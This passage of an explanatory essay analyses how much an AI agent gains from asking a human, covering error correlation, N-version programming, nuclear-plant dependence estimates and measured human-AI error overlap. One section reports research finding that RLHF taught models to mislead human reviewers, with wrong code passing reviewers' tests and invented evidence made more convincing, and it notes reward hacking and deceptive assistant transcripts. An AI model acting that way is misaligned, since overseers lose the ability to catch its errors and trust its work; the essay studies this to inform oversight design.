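(1 − λ)² / (1/τ<sub>E</sub> − λ²/τ<sub>A</sub>)

where τ<sub>E</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub> (tau) are the precisions of the engineer and the agent.

Suppose the agent's evidence has a precision of 4 and the engineer's has a precision of 2. Before looking at any evidence, the agent has a rough idea of how long such outages last, with a precision of 1. The precisions of independent sources add, so the agent's expected squared error is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 if it works alone and 1/(1 + 4 + 2) = 0.143 if it adds an independent answer from the engineer. The answer is worth the difference, 0.057. If the agent already has half of the engineer's cues, the new part of the answer has a precision of only 0.57, and the answer is worth 0.2 − 1/5.57 = 0.021, about 64% less.

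The loss is larger than one half because the engineer's answer blends old and new cues into a single number, and the agent in this model can't separate them. If the engineer listed the evidence instead, the agent could ignore what it already knew and use the rest at its full precision of 1. The answer would then be worth 0.2 − 1/6 = 0.033, a loss of only 42%. So when the agent and the engineer have read many of the same documents, it is better to ask "What do you know about this migration?" than "How long will it take?"

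Amin and colleagues prove that, when overlap is held fixed, a signal is worth less to a decision-maker who already has more precise information. If the agent's precision rose from 4 to 9, an independent answer from the engineer would be worth 0.017 instead of 0.057.

The overlap between an agent's evidence and a person's grows as the agent gathers more. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, because an AI that draws more cues from the same pool collects familiar and unfamiliar ones in fixed proportions. Their argument applies to the share of the AI's cues that the person has. When the roles are swapped and the AI consults the person, the relevant share is how many of the person's cues the AI has, and this rises as the AI collects more cues. An agent that reads all the code, logs and wiki pages will eventually have everything the engineer learned from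 them. The engineer can then add only evidence the agent can't reach, such as the memory of a conversation in the warehouse.

Dependence can also have a more abrupt effect. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. When treatment requires strong evidence, a source that is nearly worthless alone may therefore be very valuable when combined with the other. But if the two always flag the same patients, the second flag adds nothing and the chance remains 6.5%.

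### Counting the same evidence twice

These values assume that the agent knows the overlap and corrects for it. Amin and colleagues show that the actual gain from a signal is its informational value minus a behavioural penalty for using it badly. With squared errors, the penalty is the average squared distance between the decision taken and the best possible one. An agent can add up the precisions when there is no overlap. If it does the same when there is overlap, it counts the shared cues twice and relies on them too heavily, which is called correlation neglect.

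In the example, the agent's squared error under correlation neglect is 1/7 + 4λ/49. The table compares the gains from asking, as percentages of the gain from an independent answer.

| Overlap | Gain if the agent corrects for overlap | Gain under correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 66% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 12% | −7% |
| 1 | 0% | −43% |

At an overlap of one half, correlation neglect does little harm. Most of the loss occurs because the engineer knows little that the agent doesn't, and better statistics can't fix that. Above an overlap of 0.7, correlation neglect makes the agent's estimates worse than if it had never heard the answer.

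If the overlap λ is below one half, asking improves the agent's estimate however imprecise the engineer is. Above one half, asking helps only if the engineer's precision exceeds a threshold, which for this agent is 5 × (2λ − 1). At an overlap of 0.8, the agent should not ask an engineer whose precision is below 3. Between 3 and about 4.4, combining the two estimates is better than relying on either, even with the double counting. Above 4.4, the agent should adopt the engineer's answer and discard its own. Once the overlap exceeds 0.9, combining is never best, and the agent should rely on whichever party is more precise. (Amin and colleagues call that outcome automation in the original version, where the AI is the source.) These regimes all result from correlation neglect, and an agent that corrects for overlap never loses accuracy by listening.

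People do make the mistake of treating overlapping information as independent. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) gave participants estimation tasks in which several signals partly repeated the same information. On a scale where 0 means correct use of the signals and 1 means ignoring the correlation completely, the median participant scored 0.68, against 0.05 in a control group with uncorrelated signals. Raising the stakes barely changed the result, but in a simpler version of the task the median fell to 0. This suggests that participants had trouble noticing or working through the overlap and were not simply indifferent to it. Developers could program an agent to apply the right formula, but the agent would still need to know how much of the engineer's evidence it has already seen.

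The yes/no case behaves much like the numerical one if both parties also report how strong their evidence is. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to this case. By its formulas, an agent that is right 90% of the time reaches 93.7% by consulting an independent engineer who is right 80% of the time. If the agent already has half of the engineer's evidence, it reaches only 91.3%, or 91.1% if it ignores this overlap. An agent that ignores the overlap becomes less accurate by asking once the overlap exceeds about 72%.

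Kong and colleagues also show that giving a source too little weight can protect against double counting. If a decision-maker ignores the overlap but multiplies the source's evidence by a trust factor β (beta), a weak source does harm only when the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. In data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from an AI model, they estimate a β of 0.285, which would put that limit at 86%. Discounting a good source this heavily lowers accuracy. In a simulation, raising trust to the right level improved accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points for people working with GPT-4o. The overlap in these data was too small to show clearly whether the participants ignored it.

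Treating correlated sources as independent becomes more dangerous as the number of sources grows, because unanimous agreement looks more convincing. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of equally accurate advisers. For one panel size, independent advisers would all be wrong together on about one in twenty million questions. If the hidden variables that determine their answers have a correlation of 0.2, this happens on about one in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5 on about one in 66. When the advisers were all wrong, an agent that assumed they were independent would still be almost certain of their answer.

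An agent's own estimate can also come back to it in someone else's answer. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), which applies research on dependent sources to groups of AI agents, describes this in sensor networks, where a sensor's estimate passes to others, returns as part of a neighbour's estimate, and makes the first sensor overconfident. An engineer who anchors on the agent's estimate returns it in much the same way, for example by privately expecting a 90-minute outage but replying 75 after hearing that the agent expects 60.

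If the agent knows that the engineer moved halfway toward its proposal, it can work out that the engineer's own estimate was 90 and lose no information. But an agent rarely knows how far its proposal moved a person, and it can't recover the person's own estimate from a reply that consists only of "approved". With the precisions used above, an agent that takes the engineer's reply at face value still keeps 73% of the gain from an independent answer. If half the engineer's evidence is old, the agent keeps at most 36%.

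### When the quality of the answers is uncertain

To choose the best weights, the agent must know how closely the engineer's answers track the truth. It can easily collect the engineer's estimates for a hundred planned migrations and compare them with its own, but finding out how long those migrations really take is much slower. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study this problem for a person who receives an AI's prediction, and their approach also works mathematically with the roles swapped. They assume that the decision-maker knows everything about the two sets of estimates except how the source's estimates relate to the truth. They look for a rule that uses the source and, in every situation the decision-maker considers possible, does better than ignoring it.

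Such a rule exists if the engineer's estimates have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and the engineer's errors are not positively correlated with the agent's. The agent can then subtract the part of the engineer's answer that it could have predicted from its own estimate, and move its estimate slightly in the direction of what remains.

With positively correlated errors, a guaranteed gain is possible only if

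largest possible error covariance < smallest possible covariance between answer and truth × noise share

The noise share is the proportion of the variance in the agent's own estimates that comes from error. An agent with a higher noise share can tolerate more shared error because it has more to gain from asking. In simulations with an error correlation of 0.8, Byun and Wilder's rule clearly helped only when the decision-maker's own information was noisier than the source's.

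When the agent and the engineer give similar estimates, both may be close to the truth or both may be making the same mistake, and the agent can't tell which from the estimates alone. An engineer who merely repeated the agent's estimates with some random variation would still appear to track the truth, because the agent does. This is why the condition for a guaranteed gain requires the agent to be sure that the engineer tracks the truth more closely than that. If the agent knew exactly how the engineer's estimates were related to its own and to the truth, it could benefit from any answer that wasn't completely redundant, if necessary by giving it a negative weight. Without that knowledge, it might move its estimate in the wrong direction.

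Byun and Wilder prove similar results for decisions about whether to invest in a project. They also extend the negative-correlation result for numerical predictions beyond normally distributed errors. Their guarantee is deliberately strict, and an agent willing to accept a small chance of doing worse can use many sources that do not meet it.

They then measured error correlations between people and OpenAI's models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on two kinds of forecasts. The first came from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, with 7,383 human forecasts. The second predicted the effect sizes of 43 social science survey experiments run through a programme called TESS. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on TESS.

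The ForecastBench correlation probably overstates how much people's judgement overlaps with the model's. The mean squared errors were 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the model, but if these are ordinary probability forecasts of yes/no events, always answering 50% would score 0.25. Statistically recalibrating the human forecasts reduced their error to 0.15, so much of the original error was systematic. A systematic error that affects both people and the model can raise the correlation even if they know quite different things about particular events.

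Byun and Wilder also tried to lower the correlation by changing the model's instructions. They asked it to predict and correct human errors, to argue against the obvious view, to depart from its own first line of reasoning or from the human forecasters' reasons, or to use a restricted set of information. By their count, the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of task and prompting strategy: the contrarian prompt on TESS, which lowered it from 0.22 to −0.34. On ForecastBench, the same prompt lowered it from 0.96 to 0.50, while asking the model to correct human errors raised it from 0.96 to 0.995.

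| Model's instructions on TESS | Error correlation | Model's squared error | Squared error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00510 |
| Correct human errors | 0.175 | 0.0230 | 0.00520 |
| Argue against the obvious view | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00490 |
| Depart from its first reasoning | 0.213 | 0.0185 | 0.00519 |

The contrarian prompt made the model's own forecasts the least accurate of the four, but combining them with the human forecasts gave the best result. The most accurate version of the model added much less. Independence mattered more than accuracy here, but the gain was small. Recalibrated human forecasts alone had an error of 0.00524, and adding the contrarian forecasts reduced it by only 6 or 7%. The result also concerns a person consulting a model. An agent that adopted the contrarian view to make a person's answer more useful would start from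 a worse estimate of its own.

### Is there a correlation above which asking is useless?

The threshold that Guo and colleagues propose, above which combining answers can't beat the better party, is a stronger claim than Byun and Wilder's, because it would hold even if the rule's designer knew exactly how good each party is. Two equally accurate parties provide a cleaner test of their formula than the 90% agent and the 80% engineer did. If both have accuracy *a*, the formula reduces to

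threshold = *a*² / (1 − *a*)

Guo and colleagues state that this is approximately *a*. The two are equal at an accuracy of 50% (0.25/0.5 = 0.5), but the formula exceeds 1 once accuracy passes about 62%, and it gives 3.2 at 80%. The formula therefore doesn't support their example, in which two parties with 80% accuracy can complement each other only if their error correlation is below 0.8. It also doesn't support their remark that nearly perfect parties need a correlation close to zero, since both the formula and the approximation rise with accuracy.

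The problem goes beyond the approximation. In their model, each party receives a noisy signal whose strength determines that party's confidence. Clemen and Winkler analysed signals of this kind. Two equally good ones are together worth 2/(1 + ρ) independent signals, which is more than one whenever their correlation ρ is below 1. Averaging the two signals is then always at least slightly more accurate than relying on either party alone. If both parties are 80% accurate and their signals have a correlation of 0.9, the average is right 80.6% of the time. A gain this small may not justify a question.

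If one party is weaker and the rule isn't allowed to give its signal a negative weight, that signal stops helping once the correlation reaches a threshold, as with the numerical estimates. For the 90% agent and the 80% engineer, the threshold is about 0.66. This is a correlation between the underlying signals and can't be compared directly with phi. The figure also assumes that both parties report their confidence accurately. If the engineer only answers yes or no, the agent may stop gaining anything at a much lower correlation.

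Guo and colleagues' data support the weaker claim that gains shrink as errors become more correlated. They analysed 4,000 pairings of people and AI models on an image-recognition task. In the 2,153 pairs below their correlation threshold, the combination beat the better of the two by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the 1,847 pairs above it, the average gain was 0.3 points, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8. This comparison shows that highly correlated pairs gain much less, but it can't show that the gain disappears at a particular correlation. The interval is also consistent with a small gain above the threshold.

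## Why separate judges fail on the same cases

Two judges can make the same mistakes even if they use different evidence and never hear each other's answers, because some cases are hard for almost everyone. Suppose a tax program reads the table old_addresses once a year. It builds the table's name from fragments while it runs, so the full name appears nowhere in its code. The agent searches the code for the name, and the engineer checks last month's database logs. Neither finds any use of the table, so both wrongly conclude that it is unused, even though their information overlap is zero.

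Software engineers studied such coincidences long before AI agents existed, because they hoped to make critical programs safer by writing several versions of each. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and uses the majority output. If two programs each fail on one case in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one case in a million. The Airbus A310 airliner has two separately written programs for its slats and flaps. The method was expensive, so it was used mostly in safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

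### Hard cases and easy cases

A NASA memorandum by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explains why separate teams don't produce independent failures. Each case has a difficulty, θ (theta), which is the share of all the programmers who might have taken the job whose program would fail on it. If a company picks two of these programmers at random and they never communicate, both of their programs fail on that case with probability θ². The average over all cases is

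joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. A variance is never negative, so separately written programs fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every case is equally difficult.

Suppose 90% of migrations are easy and 10% are hard, and two judges come from a population that misjudges 2% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones.

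| Migrations | Share of all cases | Each judge's error rate | Both wrong, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 2.50% |
| All | 100% | 6.8% | 2.54% |

If the two judges' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.068², or 0.46%, of migrations. The actual rate is about 5.5 times that, and almost all of the joint errors are on hard migrations. The error correlation across all migrations is 0.33, although the judges' errors are independent within each group. A judge from this population gets 6.8% of all migrations wrong, but 37% of those another judge got wrong. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that one failure is evidence that the case is difficult, which makes a second failure more likely.

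Even highly accurate judges can fail on the same cases if some cases are much harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee used an invented but plausible distribution of difficulty in which the average program fails on two cases in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. With the invented distribution, the factor is only about 100, and it takes 17 programs instead of five to bring the rate below one in a billion.

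Adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely. If 60% of engineers would get a certain kind of migration wrong, an agent that goes with the majority of three engineers will be wrong 65% of the time, and one that goes with the majority of five will be wrong 68% of the time.

### Judges who work differently

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programmers from the same population, which describes two engineers with similar training better than an engineer and an AI agent. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, for instance in different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty for each case, and the formula becomes

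joint failure rate = (mean of θ<sub>A</sub>) × (mean of θ<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. Suppose the agent and the engineer each still get 50% of their hard migrations and 2% of the rest wrong, but a different tenth of the migrations is hard for each of them. They are then both wrong on only 0.23% of migrations, half the rate that independence predicts, although neither has become more accurate.

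A person and a language model acquire their skills in very different ways, so there is reason to hope for a small covariance. But models learn largely from text that people wrote, and can pick up common misconceptions from it. The theory can't show which effect is stronger, so the overlap has to be measured by testing both on the same cases. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller did find a negative correlation in one dataset, but the errors in that experiment were planted deliberately, and the later review calls the experiment rather contrived.

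The most different partner isn't always the best choice either. An engineer might be wrong on 40% of migrations, whether they are easy or hard for the agent. The covariance is then zero, but the agent and this engineer are both wrong on 2.7% of migrations, slightly more than the joint error rate of two judges with identical weaknesses in the earlier example. Littlewood and colleagues warn that in software, too, a second method can be very different from the first but so unreliable that using the better method twice leaves fewer joint failures.

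### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students received the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

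The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 shared failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence because a difference this large could hardly have arisen by chance.

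Some programs failed almost entirely on inputs where another program also failed. Program 25 failed 97 times, and program 3 failed on 94 of those inputs. If program 25 were an agent and program 3 its reviewer, the reviewer would be right on 99.8% of all inputs but catch only three of the agent's 97 mistakes. Phi for this pair is only 0.20 because program 3 also failed on some 2,200 inputs that program 25 handled correctly. Other pairs shared no failures. Program 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any of the nine programs from Virginia.

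The shared faults came from misunderstandings of mathematics. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered the case where the angle they form is zero but forgot the one where it is 180 degrees. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

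Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that it relied on a casual classroom process and inadequate testing, that the problem was too small for programs to differ much, and that experiments at UCLA had produced different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students who wrote the programs had tested them before the 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson's specification also gave the programs more room to differ, because it left programmers to choose many of the algorithms that the 64-page specification in UCLA's latest study prescribed.

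Their most important point is that programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, whereas the UCLA researchers had looked for identical faults in different programs and found few. Knight and Leveson saw such shared failures among their own programs, sometimes caused by faults in entirely unrelated parts of the code. Likewise, an agent and an engineer can both be wrong about the same case for different reasons. In the tax program example, the code misled one and the logs misled the other, and nobody stopped the deletion.

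A NASA study settled much of the dispute. Its researchers had 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, tested them on 921,000 simulated inputs, and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. Knight and John Kelly, one of his critics, co-wrote the resulting paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). All these experiments used students, so they don't show how much failures would overlap in programs written by professionals.

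Redundancy can still reduce failures when programs don't fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 0.004%. In the NASA study, the average rate fell from 0.6% to 0.02%. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three in Knight and Leveson's data did considerably worse than some single programs.

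### How nuclear engineers estimate dependence

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants need to estimate how often one person's mistake will be followed by another. Many use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1983) set out in their *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst first estimates the probability that a person fails at a task if nothing earlier affects them. If the preceding task has failed, the analyst raises this probability according to one of five levels of dependence. The analyst chooses the level based on how closely the two tasks are related and how close together they are in time and space.

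The formulas apply to any successive tasks, including checking someone else's work. Suppose an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position 1% of the time, and a colleague who checks it independently would miss the mistake 1% of the time.

| Dependence | Probability that the checker misses the mistake | With *k* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 15% |
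| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

With zero dependence, the valve stays in the wrong position once in 10,000 times. With high dependence, this happens about once in 200 times, and the check prevents only half of the mistakes.

Each of the three middle formulas is a weighted average of *k* and 1, where 1 means certain failure. The weight on 1 is 5%, 14.3% or 50%, and it equals the share of opportunities lost to dependence. For the 90% accurate agent and the 80% accurate engineer, that share was 60% at a phi of 0.4, which is above the 50% for THERP's "high" dependence.

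The weights have little empirical support. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park began the revision with data from student operators who ran a simulated reactor start-up. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated weights between 20% and 100%. But each estimate rests on 12 to 16 students, and only one or two of them failed at both actions. One of the 100% figures comes from a single student. The estimates also depend heavily on *k*, which Yang and Park set at 0.1% for every action because the failure rates in their data already included the effects of earlier actions. In one pair, the overall failure rate for the later action was 33%. Using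 that rate as *k* lowers the estimated weight from 53% to about 30%.

The same student carried out both actions, so the data don't show how a second person checks the first one's work. THERP's levels help show how quickly dependence reduces the value of a check, but a designer can't use them to determine how dependent a particular engineer and agent are.

### Errors that survive testing

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, which surprised them. One explanation they suggest is that testing removes unusual faults and leaves common ones. A test is likely to reveal a slip that only one programmer makes. But if most people misunderstand some part of the problem, the person who designs the tests may misunderstand it too.

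The UCLA study contains a hint of this. Of the 82 faults that its researchers removed before accepting the programs, only two formed an identical pair, compared with two of the five that later tests uncovered. These numbers are too small to prove anything. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) analyse the trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs' remaining failures more alike.

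Training a language model on human approval can have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training adjusts the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This tends to remove mistakes that people notice, because those lower the rating, but it doesn't penalize mistakes that they overlook.

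Suppose a coding agent makes 20 mistakes per 100 migrations, and a reviewer would notice 15 and miss five. If training removes 12 of the noticeable ones, the agent's accuracy rises from 80% to 92%, while the reviewer's catch rate falls from 75% to 37.5%. Joint error stays at 5% because the five mistakes the reviewer would miss remain. The training has helped, but it has also made asking less valuable, because the reviewer now has only three mistakes to correct instead of 15.

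If training made a model's mistakes harder to notice but left their number unchanged, joint error would rise. This can happen because a convincing wrong answer gets the same approval as a right one and may be easier to learn.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found the more harmful pattern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs, and compared each with its version before RLHF. For the questions, they tried two rewards, one based on people's ratings for this task and the other on general preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, to imitate the checks that people made in a pilot study. People then had three minutes to judge an answer, or ten to judge a program.

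Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but correctness hardly improved. People also approved more of the wrong outputs:

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only for items that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't be due to training having removed the easy mistakes and left the difficult ones. People also spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

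The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that reviewers look for. On the reading questions, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

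Later work has cast doubt on how much of this applies to ordinary training. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, based on a review of the original code. They argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They did not correct the other experiments, and they describe their evidence as not comprehensive.

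Wen and colleagues' percentages are therefore not a good guide to how much RLHF misleads people in general. Even if the critics are right about the bugs, people did approve more of these models' mistakes, so optimising a model against a flawed substitute for human judgement can produce errors that people miss. It is unclear how often developers' usual training does this. To find out for a particular agent, developers would need to compare the share of its errors that reviewers catch before and after training, and judge correctness by something other than the reviewers' approval.

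## Measured overlap between human and AI errors

Researchers measure this overlap by giving people and models the same items separately and counting how often both are right, both are wrong, only the person is right, or only the model is right. The overlap varies widely between tasks, so no single figure describes it in general. In Byun and Wilder's two sets of forecasts, the correlation was 0.22 in one and 0.96 in the other.

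### Photographs and diagnoses

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same 4,800 images. For some images, all six people who saw them answered correctly and confidently, while at most one of the five networks did. For other images, the pattern was reversed.

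They measured overlap by estimating how strongly each party leaned towards each category and correlating those leanings, rather than by calculating phi. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

They then worked out when a person and a network together beat both two people and two networks. This is harder than beating one network, and it is the relevant test for a designer who could consult a second model instead of interrupting a person. If the network is the stronger party and both signals are equally noisy, their model implies that the mixed pair beats two networks when

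(1 + *t*² − 2ρ*t*) / (1 − ρ²) > 2 / (1 + ρ′)

Here *t* is the strength of the person's signal divided by the network's, ρ is the correlation between person and network, and ρ′ is the correlation between two networks. The right side is Clemen and Winkler's count of how many independent signals two equally good sources are worth, and the left side is the same count for a person and a network.

With correlations close to the measured ones (0.33 and 0.71), *t* must be at least 0.72. So if the networks classify 90% of the images correctly, the person must classify about 69% correctly. If the person's signal were uncorrelated with the network's, 36% would be enough. Across 320 comparisons, mixed pairs won only in a fairly narrow band where people and networks performed at similar levels. Adding a person outside that band may still improve slightly on a single network, but adding a second network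 would help more.

A diagnosis has far more than 16 possible answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases that other users submit. Physicians had entered 40,762 lists of likely diagnoses before seeing the solutions. Five language models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

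A single physician named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model missed. For the best model, this means that in about 10 of every 100 cases the model was wrong and the physician was right, and in about 24 both were wrong. The correlation between their errors (phi) is about 0.3. Groups of five physicians named the correct diagnosis in 78% of all cases and in 55% to 65% of those a model missed.

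Adding one physician's list of diagnoses to any model's list improved accuracy, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. A diagnosis received more points if it ranked higher on a list and if the list came from a more accurate source. When both were wrong, a physician and a model put the same wrong diagnosis first less often than two models did, so points accumulated on correct diagnoses and were spread across different wrong ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit for real clinics, because the platform's editors may favour instructive cases over both routine and very difficult ones.

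### A model far ahead of its raters

People have less to correct in newer models' answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) covers 1,886 items: science and logic questions, fact searches, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an assistant may be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and 420 people recruited online together gave three to five answers per item. The study used the majority answer for both the model and the people.

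Xu and colleagues used 952 items to test routing, which means choosing between the model's answer and the human answer item by item. The model was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, compared with about 15.5% if their errors had been independent. The overlap in errors therefore removed roughly two fifths of the cases where choosing the human answer would have corrected the model.

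The best routing rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from zero. Its designers had planned for a gain like the 1.6 points that Jain and colleagues found in an earlier fact-checking study. The rules compared the confidence of both parties or applied thresholds to it, and they kept the model's answer on at least 93% of the items. On the deception transcripts, the model was as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones, so its confidence did not indicate when to use the human answer.

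The disagreements followed a pattern. In the fact searches, all 12 questions that only the people got right needed a single lookup, while the model was better at chaining several facts. In one set of transcripts, people noticed assistants that manipulated users socially, for example by steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address. The model detected technical threats, such as suspicious links disguised as teaching material.

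### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

Shi and colleagues (October 2026) chose tasks on which people and models are closer in accuracy. Their 3,957 items come from eight datasets and mostly resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether a household robot should refuse an order or whether an assistant's last message is deceptive. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. They treated three raters as a committee, taking the most common answer as the committee's, and had each model answer five times.

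The unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so an oracle router, which always picks the correct answer if either has it, would reach 78.0%. If their errors had been independent, that 12.7% would have been 21.7%. The committees were right on only 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, far below their overall accuracy.

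A second model would have been a worse partner than the committees. On the test items, phi was 0.41 between the committees and a model, but 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. An oracle router choosing between people and a model would reach 78.1% or 79.1% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 74.9% for one choosing between the two models. The committees were less accurate overall than Gemini but corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes on seven of the eight datasets, so independence mattered more than accuracy here, at least for supplying corrections.

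The average does not show the large differences between tasks. The table covers the six largest datasets in the test set, with phi calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Task | Items | Committee right | Sonnet right | Opportunity | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about cultures | 1,227 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 10.9% | 0.42 |
| Orders to a household robot | 511 | 84.7% | 78.3% | 10.0% | 0.56 |
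| Which reply a user preferred | 412 | 46.1% | 53.4% | 17.0% | 0.18 |
| Deceptive messages | 371 | 46.9% | 46.6% | 14.9% | 0.41 |
| Fact searches | 240 | 80.4% | 81.2% | 10.0% | 0.33 |
| Puzzles and language questions | 238 | 39.9% | 49.2% | 11.3% | 0.37 |

The robot orders have the highest correlation, but people would also be most useful as approvers there. On orders that spelled out the objects and actions, the committees correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees accepted. The committees were also overcautious. They refused 15 safe orders that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one safe order that they accepted. If an unsafe action is much worse than a needless refusal, people add more value than their accuracy alone would indicate.

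### The same tasks with AI help

Other raters judged the same items with help from a model. In one condition, they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the item into subtasks, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest to the rater. The committees' overall accuracy barely changed, but they corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes.

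| Condition | Compared with | Committee right overall | Right where the model is wrong | Opportunity | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 12.7% | 0.39 |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 7.1% | 0.62 |
| Unaided | Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 13.2% | 0.41 |
| Subtasks | Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 8.0% | 0.68 |

The values of phi, and the opportunities with help, can be calculated from the reported accuracies. With help, the committees' errors became about as correlated with the model's errors as a second model's errors were. Where the model was right, the committees improved by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks, so the overall accuracy does not show the loss.

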